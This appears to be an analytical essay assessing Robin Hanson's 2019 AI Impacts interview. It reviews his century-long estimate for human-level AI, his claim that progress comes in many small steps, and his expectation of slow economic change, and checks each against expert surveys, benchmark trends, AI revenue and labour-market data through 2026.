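# Robin Hanson's 2019 AI Impacts Interview and How Its Forecasts Have Fared

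## What Hanson said in 2019 and where the century estimate came from

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has spent well over a decade arguing against the idea that artificial intelligence will transform the world suddenly and soon. On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts, a project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to study the future of AI. Hanson argued that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do, was not close and would come through many small advances. He also argued that people who think seriously about the future were giving its risks far too much attention. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* contains the transcript and the organisation's summary. The summary is more definite about dates than anything Hanson said.

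Hanson worked in AI before becoming an economist. His George Mason University staff biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, a doctorate in social science, and many years of work on prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Much of the 2019 interview goes back to an older dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with Hanson. The two argued in a series of posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects both exchanges. "Foom" is the scenario in which a single AI system, in one place, improves itself so fast that nobody can react once it starts. If AI will arrive that way, and nobody can predict when, the only safe time to prepare is now. Hanson accepted this reasoning but doubted the scenario. *Hanson on intelligence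 explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book on what the scenario requires: a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new software architecture, keeps it secret, and within days to months outgrows the rest of the world economy. Hanson likened this to a comic-book plot and listed fifteen reasons for doubt. One was that, in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to system performance.

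The argument that Hanson put to Bergal and Long has four steps:

1. Human-level AI is far off. Researchers with long and broad experience know how many kinds of problem remain unsolved, and they say that the field is not close.
2. Progress is not lumpy, which is to say that most of it comes from many small advances, so there will be warning before human-level AI arrives.
3. People handle problems best once concrete systems exist, because until then they know little about what could go wrong.
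4. Large efforts on AI risk in 2019 were therefore mistimed, although a small core of people should keep asking whether the time had come.

Hanson's argument depends on the first step more than it may seem to. Someone who accepts the second and third steps but expects human-level AI in fifteen years could reasonably conclude that the warnings are due about now. Hanson was also most alone on this first step. Bergal and Long's series included Christiano and three other researchers (Ernest Davis, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave), all fairly optimistic about safety. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) reported that they all seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Announcing the Hanson interview, Bergal (2019) contrasted Hanson's estimate of a century or more with the 50 years that AI researchers tend to give, and attributed much of his disagreement with the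 AI risk community to that gap.

### What Hanson said about the date

AI Impacts, summarising the interview in its own words, wrote that Hanson thinks AI is "probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". In the transcript, Long reminds Hanson of a 2012 estimate of at least a century and maybe a great many, and asks whether it is still roughly right. Hanson doesn't give a date. He says most people agree that the median and mean time to AI could be long, distinguishes this from the chance that it arrives surprisingly early, and then discusses lumpiness.

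Hanson then used a mean wait of 200 years as an illustration. If AI arrives in one leap, each year carries a 1-in-200 chance, which Hanson called "pretty high" and enough to justify acting at once. If progress comes in small steps, the wait will be close to the mean, perhaps within 10%, and the chance for next year is far below half a percent. Later Bergal remarked that a century or more was longer than many researchers' estimates. Hanson did not dispute the figure and defended the reasoning behind it. In 2019, then, Hanson stood by the 2012 method and said flatly that human-level AI was not soon, but gave no new number.

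Critics sometimes took Hanson to be making a stronger claim. Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, disputed the claim that human-level AI is definitely not going to happen in the next 20 years, while admitting that Hanson "didn't exactly say" it. Hanson did not rule out human-level AI in that period. When Bergal described safety research that assumes human-level AI within about 20 years, he had no objection to the research if the assumption held, but said the question was how likely it was.

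Experts surveyed directly gave earlier dates than Hanson, though each survey defined its target differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, around the time Hanson made his original estimate. The median respondent gave even odds that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human by 2040–2050. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, set a harder target, which was unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 machine learning researchers who answered in 2016 gave this even odds within 45 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, within months of the interview, in which respondents gave even odds that by 2060 machines will be able to do all or almost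 all the tasks that humans can do now. Stricter definitions should produce later dates, but even the strictest of these produced a date well short of a century, so Hanson's estimate is longer because he asked a different question, not because of how the surveys defined their targets.

### The 2012 calculation

In August 2012, after attending a conference on probability in AI, Hanson published *AI Progress Estimate* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked how much of the gap between AI's abilities twenty years earlier and human-level ability had since closed. For the areas close to probability, Hanson guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

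From there the estimate is arithmetic. Call the share *f*. A field that covers *f* in twenty years moves at *f*/20 a year and has 1 − *f* still to go, so if the pace holds:

years remaining = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

The estimate is 380 years if *f* is 5%, 180 years if it is 10%, and 80 years if it is 20%. Hanson's "at least a century" was thus a cautious reading of a range that began at 180 years. He called this an outside view calculation, meaning one based on how similar cases have gone rather than on the details of the case at hand (the inside view).

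The formula is very sensitive to small differences when the percentage is low. Few people could say with confidence whether their field had come 5% or 10% of the way to an endpoint nobody has seen, but that difference moves the forecast by two centuries.

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017, mostly in conversation at conferences and private events. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulates them. The main ones are below. The years the formula gives are counted from the date of each answer.

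| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
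| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
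| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Faltings and Kautz both told Hanson that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions (as in drawing up a timetable), had reached human level twenty years earlier. On language, Cardie's answer in 2013 was twice Kautz's in 2016, so the formula gave estimates a century apart for two experts on much the same subject. Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in those two decades.

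With a spread from zero to several thousand years, it also matters which subfields count. Human-level AI might depend on even the slowest of them, or a few fast ones might be enough. Hanson guarded against one bias by asking about each field as people had conceived it twenty years before, since in hindsight anyone can define an area in which progress has been great.

AI Impacts wrote above its table that only one respondent had observed acceleration, but the table's column on pace lists four. Three of them answered in 2015 or 2016.

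### Why ask for a fraction and not a date

In the interview, Bergal objected that researchers give dates around 50 years away. Hanson agreed, but said the question was whether to believe them, since the same people give inconsistent answers when asked similar things in different ways. For example, he said, they expect people to lose their jobs much later than they expect computers to do most everything, "like a factor of two or something".

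The gap is larger than Hanson remembered. Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for every task. Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, because the question was about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

Hanson's explanation came from construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people trust simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something abstractly, in "far" mode, but see only the details when they think about it up close, in "near" mode. Someone may feel sure of a happy lifelong marriage but unsure how next week with a particular partner will go, although the marriage consists of such weeks. Asking researchers when AI in general will arrive puts them in far mode. When they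 think instead about how much progress the problems they work on have seen in twenty years, they remember the obstacles that remain. Hanson thought their estimates of this past progress were a more reliable basis for projection.

This is a good argument against taking the dates at face value, but a much weaker one for trusting the fractions. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) gave possible reasons why the two kinds of answer disagree, and several count against Hanson's. The sample was small, and Hanson gathered it in conversation, so respondents may have drifted toward his views. The fraction may be too hard to estimate. Respondents may also expect the fraction to grow exponentially and, because such growth is steady, not think of it as acceleration. They could then sincerely answer "5%, no acceleration" and still expect a date only decades away.

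### The check against a larger survey

In 2020 Bergal returned to the question with data from the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which had also asked how long each had worked in a subfield and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the subfield had come in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates Hanson's answers and the survey's at a constant rate, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human-level performance. Hanson's roughly 15 answers gave a median of 372 years from 2020, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies. The 107 usable answers from the 2016 survey gave 36 years, or 2056.

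The 2016 respondents' median answer to the direct question was also that date, 40 years from 2016. So in the larger sample, the conflict that had led Hanson to distrust the direct question disappeared, at least for the group as a whole.

Hanson replied in a February 2020 email that the 2012 question had gone only to people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked Bergal to limit the new sample in the same way. When Bergal did, the median rose to 142 years. The median for respondents with under ten years in their field was 24 years. More experienced respondents gave longer estimates, as Hanson expected, but only eight respondents met the twenty-year test, and their median was still far below 372.

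The difference is harder to interpret. Veterans may know better how much remains, as Hanson believed, and newcomers may be too easily impressed. Or, if most of the progress is recent, both groups may be accurately reporting what they saw, because a veteran's average includes the slow early years and a newcomer's does not. The second explanation has more evidence behind it. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up, and Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave when asked directly. If long experience taught researchers that human-level AI was far away, senior researchers should have given later dates.

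The time remaining depends heavily on whether the pace of progress stays constant. A field that has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, or half a percentage point a year, would need another 180 years at that pace. If the pace instead grew smoothly and doubled every ten years, a rate invented for this illustration, the field would need about 37.5 years. Counted from 2012, that ends around 2050, at the end of the range that Müller and Bostrom's experts gave. The same doubling cuts the remaining time from 380 years to about 48 for a field that has covered 5% in twenty years, and from 80 years to about 27 for one that has covered 20%. Answers of 5% and 20% to Hanson's question about the fraction covered therefore imply dates three centuries apart at a constant pace, but about two decades apart with the doubling.

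In 2012 a constant pace was a fair assumption, because the people Hanson asked that year had noticed no acceleration. Hanson also said in the AI Impacts interview that the projection would hold only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stayed much the same: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." By 2016, four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who had commented on the pace said it had picked up.

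## Whether AI progress came in many small steps

Hanson's forecast depends on smooth progress, which would make an early surprise very unlikely. If human-level AI takes a single leap, with a mean wait of 200 years (his illustrative figure), the chance that it arrives within seven years is 1 − (199/200)⁷, or about 3.4%. If it takes many small steps and the standard deviation of the wait is only about 10% of the mean, arrival that soon would be nearly ten standard deviations early, with a probability of practically zero.

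A few steps are enough to make most of this difference. Suppose researchers must finish *k* stages in order, each as unpredictable as the single leap but with a mean of 200/*k* years. The spread of the total wait is then 1/√*k* of its mean, so narrowing it to 10% requires a hundred stages. But two stages already reduce the chance of arrival within seven years to 0.23%, and four reduce it to about 1 in 70,000.

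None of this shows that 200 years is the right mean. If the mean were 30 years, smooth progress would make it very likely that human-level AI arrives in about 30 years. The interview combines three claims that need separate evidence: that progress is smooth, that it is slow, and that intelligence consists of many separate tools that people have to build one at a time. Hanson took the slow pace from his 2012 survey. His evidence for the other two claims came mostly from outside AI.

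### Hanson's evidence that progress is smooth

Hanson told Bergal and Long that research on innovation finds it consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones. His example was a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. In that record, speed and energy efficiency rise fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also need many small ones to make them work, which spreads out their effect.

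Progress in other technologies has been less regular. In *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, AI Impacts found at least seven jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including two that equaled more than a hundred years.

Hanson's most concrete measure of lumpiness was citations. His earlier blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, cited a finding that if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution of citations follows the same curve in most fields. He argued that if machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they did not.

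The uniformity is also a reason to doubt the measure, since a measure that gives the same result for every field may not show when a field is different. Hanson considered the possibility that citations follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, which would make the curve look the same however lumpy the field was, but he thought this unlikely.

Byrnes made a related objection in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, arguing that mathematics and engineering have the usual citation curve and still produce surprises. The Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman had built on Richard Hamilton's ideas from the 1980s, so the progress was gradual in hindsight, but until the proof appeared nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. The Wright brothers' aeroplane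 surprised people in the same way. I think Byrnes is right, and that the citation evidence is the weakest part of Hanson's case.

One obvious candidate for a lump was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hanson admitted that it did not fit a picture in which all teams progress equally at all times, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He recalled a blog post which found that Go programs had jumped ahead of trend when plotted against time, but not when plotted against computing power. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, and Yudkowsky took it as evidence for sudden gains. Hanson replied that one big lump, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change your estimate of the overall distribution, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

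The point about computing power supports the view that progress is smooth but undermines the view that it is slow, because if ability follows computing power, it can rise as fast as companies can buy chips. In the interview, Bergal noted that some people extrapolate the growth of computing power, estimate how much a powerful system would need, and arrive at earlier dates than Hanson's. Hanson answered that computers had passed the cockroach in computing power long ago and the mouse more recently, yet no machine could do what either animal does. He allowed that with enough computing power, a machine learning algorithm might find the right system by searching for it. How soon that could happen depends on how simple the system is.

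### Many tools and messy details

Hanson thought intelligence was complex. In industry, schools and firms, he said, most of the value lies in specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines in which 100 lines do 90% of the work. Because the brain runs in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist could understand nearly all of that volume and still know little about the rest of the program, which handles rare but important situations.

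Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since one species pulled far ahead of the others. Hanson reads the research as showing that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. In his account, modest improvements in watching, imitating, fine movement and speech took our ancestors past a threshold, after which culture could accumulate. But if so, small changes in a mechanism can produce a very large change in results. Hanson's earlier post lists the origin of humans, along with nuclear weapons, among the cases where a particular big innovation brought much of the value.

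In the interview, Hanson said the most direct evidence that would change his mind would be large innovations that transformed a system's performance. He suggested experiments that vary a system's architecture separately from the effort put into building it. If a better architecture gives a 10% gain, it hardly affects when human-level AI arrives, but if it gives a hundredfold gain, one team could suddenly get far ahead of the others. An artificial insect that survived in a complicated world with predators and parasites, even a simulated one, would also impress him. A machine that only reproduced a bee's dance, smell and touch would not count.

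Seven months earlier, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) had discussed a different kind of lumpiness, which concerns how wide a range of tasks one system performs. He reviewed a proposal by Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, a system trained end to end usually beats one that people have divided into parts, so a single general agent would eventually outperform the services. Hanson called it "a vast exaggeration" to conclude that much larger systems would have little internal structure. He wrote that the best systems of 2019 already had a lot of structure and that systems of wider scope would need more.

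### Progress was fairly smooth, but it was not slow

The best-known measure of the pace since 2019 comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and worked out how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019, rising from a few seconds to around 50 minutes in early 2025. At that rate, it would reach nearly seven hours by late 2026. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the trend.

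The growth in task length is smooth, as Hanson expected, and very steep. Task length doesn't measure the share of the distance to human-level AI, so its seven-month doubling time doesn't fit directly into his formula, but it does make a constant pace hard to defend. The pace has changed without any single leap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in late 2025 that its index of many benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

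Progress on particular problems looks much more sudden. When Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The jump looks sudden partly because, when a benchmark's problems are of similar difficulty, a steady rise in ability quickly takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

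Progress on famous open problems has followed the same pattern. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This statement about the limits of efficient algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s.

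Both resemble Byrnes's example of Perelman. Hanson could reply that two such results within three months suggest a general rise in ability that crossed many thresholds, rather than a separate lump for each proof. The trend data support that reply. But it also makes smoothness less useful in practice, because someone watching a particular problem would have had little warning that AI was about to solve it.

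### One general tool with many small improvements

Developers build the models behind this progress in broadly the same way. They train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further on feedback and on tasks whose answers they can check. The same model can then write software, prove theorems and draft letters. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence consists mostly of separate, specific tools.

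*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, nevertheless scored Hanson slightly ahead. It credited him with expecting AI designs to converge and improvements to spread easily between projects, and with emphasizing computing power. The amount used in machine learning, the review noted, doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had suggested in the debate that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

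The clearest evidence against Hanson is Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless, and language models have since far surpassed it. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson had not expected something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to exist. A commenter on the same review similarly complained that Hanson's view implied each skill would need custom engineering.

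The review found the argument about simple architectures harder to score, because neither man had made a clear prediction. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. That supports Hanson's expectation of many small improvements but not his view on tools, because engineers made the improvements to one general system. Each improvement could therefore help with a wide range of tasks at once, so this kind of progress can be fast as well as gradual.

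Hanson accepted some of this early, writing in *Foom Update* (Hanson, 2022) that relatively simple architectures had performed very well on an "impressively wide range of tasks". He also thought architecture substantially influenced performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. This was a step towards the evidence he had asked for in 2019, but he did not say whether architecture's influence was closer to 10% or a factor of 100.

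Hanson saw little support for Foom, the scenario in which one system improves itself beyond everyone's reach within days, partly because the new systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That is out of date, since AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. People still direct much of the work, and the improvement has taken years, so this is not Foom. But AI's work on AI could speed up progress, a possibility that Hanson's projection from past decades left out.

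His point about messy details has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the test targets weak spots and is less informative about how often models fail in ordinary use.

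Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. If intelligence needed a hundred thousand unrelated tricks, the failures might be more scattered, though seeing may itself depend on many small details.

Robots are a closer match for Hanson's insect. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a single model, π0.5, could direct a robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. This suggests that the general approach extends to physical work. But tidying a room for a few minutes is much easier than surviving among predators and parasites, as an insect must.

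### A few leaders close together

Lumpiness also bears on who ends up with powerful AI. In 2022 Hanson noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

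So far, no single project has left the rest behind. Development is still far more concentrated than in most industries, partly because computing power is expensive. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders cannot be sure how close the race is. A lead of a few months matters more when abilities double every seven months than it would at the pace Hanson had in mind.

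### What this does to the century estimate

Forecasters now give dates much less than a century away. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

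The condition excludes the possibility that Hanson thought most likely. The definition also leaves out most physical work, which human-level AI would have to be able to do, although it sets a higher bar for office work than matching a typical person. The institute collected the answers in April and May, before the mathematical results of that autumn.

Hanson's own formula offers another check on the estimate. At a constant pace, a wait of 24 years from 2026 would mean that AI had covered about 45% of the distance that remained in 2006, while a wait of a century would mean it had covered only a sixth. For language, mathematics and programming, a sixth is no longer believable. Someone who still expects a century has to argue that physical skill and reliability in messy situations make up most of the distance, and that the AI now doing research will do little to shorten the wait.

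## Whether AI has changed the economy slowly

Hanson's later writing focuses more on how slowly AI will change the economy than on how far off human-level AI is. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong. Firms might take decades to learn how to use a machine that can do most office work, and machines that fall far short of a human mind could still put many people out of work. Evidence that human-level AI is less than a century away therefore doesn't refute Hanson's view of the economy, and a stable labour market doesn't make a century-long wait more likely.

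### Counting automation job by job

In the 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson suggested measuring economic change with O*NET, a US government database of occupations that rates how automated each job is on a scale of one to five. He proposed tracking these ratings to see whether different kinds of job were becoming automated, or whether automation had begun to affect pay. Doing so would help people judge when to prepare for large effects on jobs, though it would not warn of more extreme scenarios.

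In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) tested what predicted how automated jobs were, using 1,505 expert reports on 832 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019. Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation. The best 25 of the 251 job features they tested explained about 55%, and adding the other measures improved the prediction only slightly.

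The 25 features were mundane. Hanson wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that the strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and that another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. The features that best predicted automation did not change in twenty years, so there was no sign of a new kind of automation. On average, pay and employment did not change when a job became more automated. *Economics Letters* published a shortened version of the study, and the study's results match what Hanson told Bergal and Long.

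Hanson was disputing the forecast that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs in ten years. As he recounted in *Automation*, the moderator of a televised Democratic presidential debate in October 2019 cited a study suggesting this. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that a change that large should already have visible precursors, and they found none. A later Bureau of Labor Statistics article followed the occupations people most often cite as at risk and also found little support for the idea that job losses were accelerating.

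This is good evidence that deep learning had not transformed work by 2019, but weaker evidence that automation has no effect on pay or employment. O*NET updates only about a hundred occupations a year and had rated most of them twice by 2019, according to *Within occupation changes dominate changes in what workers do* (2020). Scholl and Hanson had fewer than two reports per job on average, so a typical measured change is the difference between two ratings taken years apart. Random error in those differences makes any real link with pay look weaker than it is. Hanson also acknowledged that language habits might hide a rise in automation, perhaps because people stop thinking of familiar machines as automated.

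Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers had "little to fear" if an automation revolution did come, but their data cannot support that because they cover a period in which, by their own account, no revolution happened. In May 2025 Hanson added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data did not change the results much. Even with those years, the data mostly predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own.

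### Why Hanson expects the effects to take decades

Hanson makes the economic argument most fully in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on Overcoming Bias from about spring 2025. "GPT" here refers to a general purpose technology, not OpenAI's models. Such a technology is useful across the economy, as steam and electricity are.

Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because, besides buying the machines, firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, meaning the other equipment, skills and systems that make a new technology useful. In the standard example, electricity, many factories first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

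Hanson argues that economists who knew this history were "basically right" about the internet in the 1990s. It had big effects, but they took much longer than enthusiasts had promised. Andrew McAfee, who studies how technology changes business, expects generative AI to take effect faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replied that getting economic value from AI takes far more than that, and many people have found it hard.

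Hanson also counts four booms since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together. Three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end "soon". Three completed booms are few to generalise from, and his prediction is difficult to test because it has no date. A crash would not settle how useful AI is, since the one in 2000 did not stop the internet from spreading.

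Hanson had already predicted a bust in 2016. *This AI boom will also bust* compared two innovations in pipes. One makes all pipes cheaper, which brings large gains because pipes have many small uses. The other improves only the very largest pipes. Hanson thought deep learning was closer to the second, since it helped most with a few unusually large prediction problems. A reader commenting on the post on the forum LessWrong asked whether more general systems that needed less data might replace the current ones before any bust. That is closer to what happened, because a firm can now use a language model without any training data of its own.

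In the 2025 post, Hanson had in mind effects large enough to notice in GDP growth or workforce participation. Millions of people paying about $10 a month for language models did not count. When a reader suggested a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias comments, "I'd bet that they won't go far out of the usual ranges."

### Growth, productivity and participation in 2026

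US growth is currently high, but the quarterly figures swing widely. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year.

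AI already shows up in these figures, though perhaps not in the way Hanson meant. In *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributed the growth in the quarter's first estimate to AI investment and consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later gets useful work out of it, and this spending would fall if the boom ended.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether firms are getting value from AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), published before GDP was revised upward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported a 2.1% rise over the whole year. That is faster than in the slow decade before the pandemic, but close to the average since the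 late 1940s.

The labour market also looks fairly normal. In *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), Xinhua reported an unemployment rate of 4% and a participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) of 61.8%. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), Rainey pointed out that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Mass automation could shrink the labour force, but so could retirement and very low immigration. If machines were displacing many workers, unemployment should be rising too, because most people who lose a job look for another.

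Hanson is ahead so far by this test, but the test can miss real effects. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested that AI might keep growth on trend in an economy that would otherwise be shrinking. When the labour force shrinks, ordinary GDP growth requires more output from each remaining worker, so AI could be contributing even when growth looks normal.

Hanson allows for the possibility of sudden mass automation. In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, he suggested defining it as a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. Investors would split a diversified fund into two assets, one that keeps its value only if this happens and one that keeps it only if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first as insurance, and its share of the total price would indicate how likely traders thought the event was. Hanson put the cost of insuring a $30,000 job against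 a 1% annual risk at about $300 a year.

### Younger workers and software

AI could also be having large effects on particular groups that don't show up in the national figures. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the question, expects AI to affect entry-level jobs but saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). If firms respond mainly by hiring fewer beginners and keeping existing staff, the effects could take years to appear in overall employment.

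In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of severe losses of white-collar jobs.

AI has advanced furthest into ordinary work in software. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes how a company could still judge engineers by how well they wrote code in 2025, but by 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code had largely taken over that task. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. This fits the suggestion in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

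### AI revenue and a losing bet

Hanson's worst miss on economics was his bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. On Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, which describes the bet, 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, according to figures quoted in *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*. Even without further growth, total revenue would have passed $1 billion well before 2025.

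*Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* (Paoli, 2025) reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025. By February 2026 the annual rate was $25 billion, according to press reports cited in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Revenue had grown 25-fold in the two and a half years to February 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. That pace may not have lasted, since Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

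The bet shows that Hanson underestimated how quickly people would pay for AI, but it doesn't settle whether AI has changed the economy slowly. Even $25 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's US output, and some of it comes from other countries. Revenue can grow extremely fast for years before it matters much to GDP. Revenue is also only a rough measure of AI's value, because a subscription may be worth far more or far less to a customer than it costs.

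### Whether AI can do the reorganising itself

The main argument against Hanson is that AI, unlike steam or electricity, might help redesign the firms that use it. When a commenter said this under the 2025 post, Hanson answered that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task of reorg work anytime soon". Another commenter expected AI to be a cheap substitute for human brains by the end of the decade, and Hanson replied that people had promised the same in every earlier boom.

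Some reorganisation is already happening quickly. In early 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying AI tools meant it needed fewer workers (AI Frontiers, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 2026). Companies have reasons to present job cuts as technical progress, so the announcement alone doesn't prove that AI could do the work.

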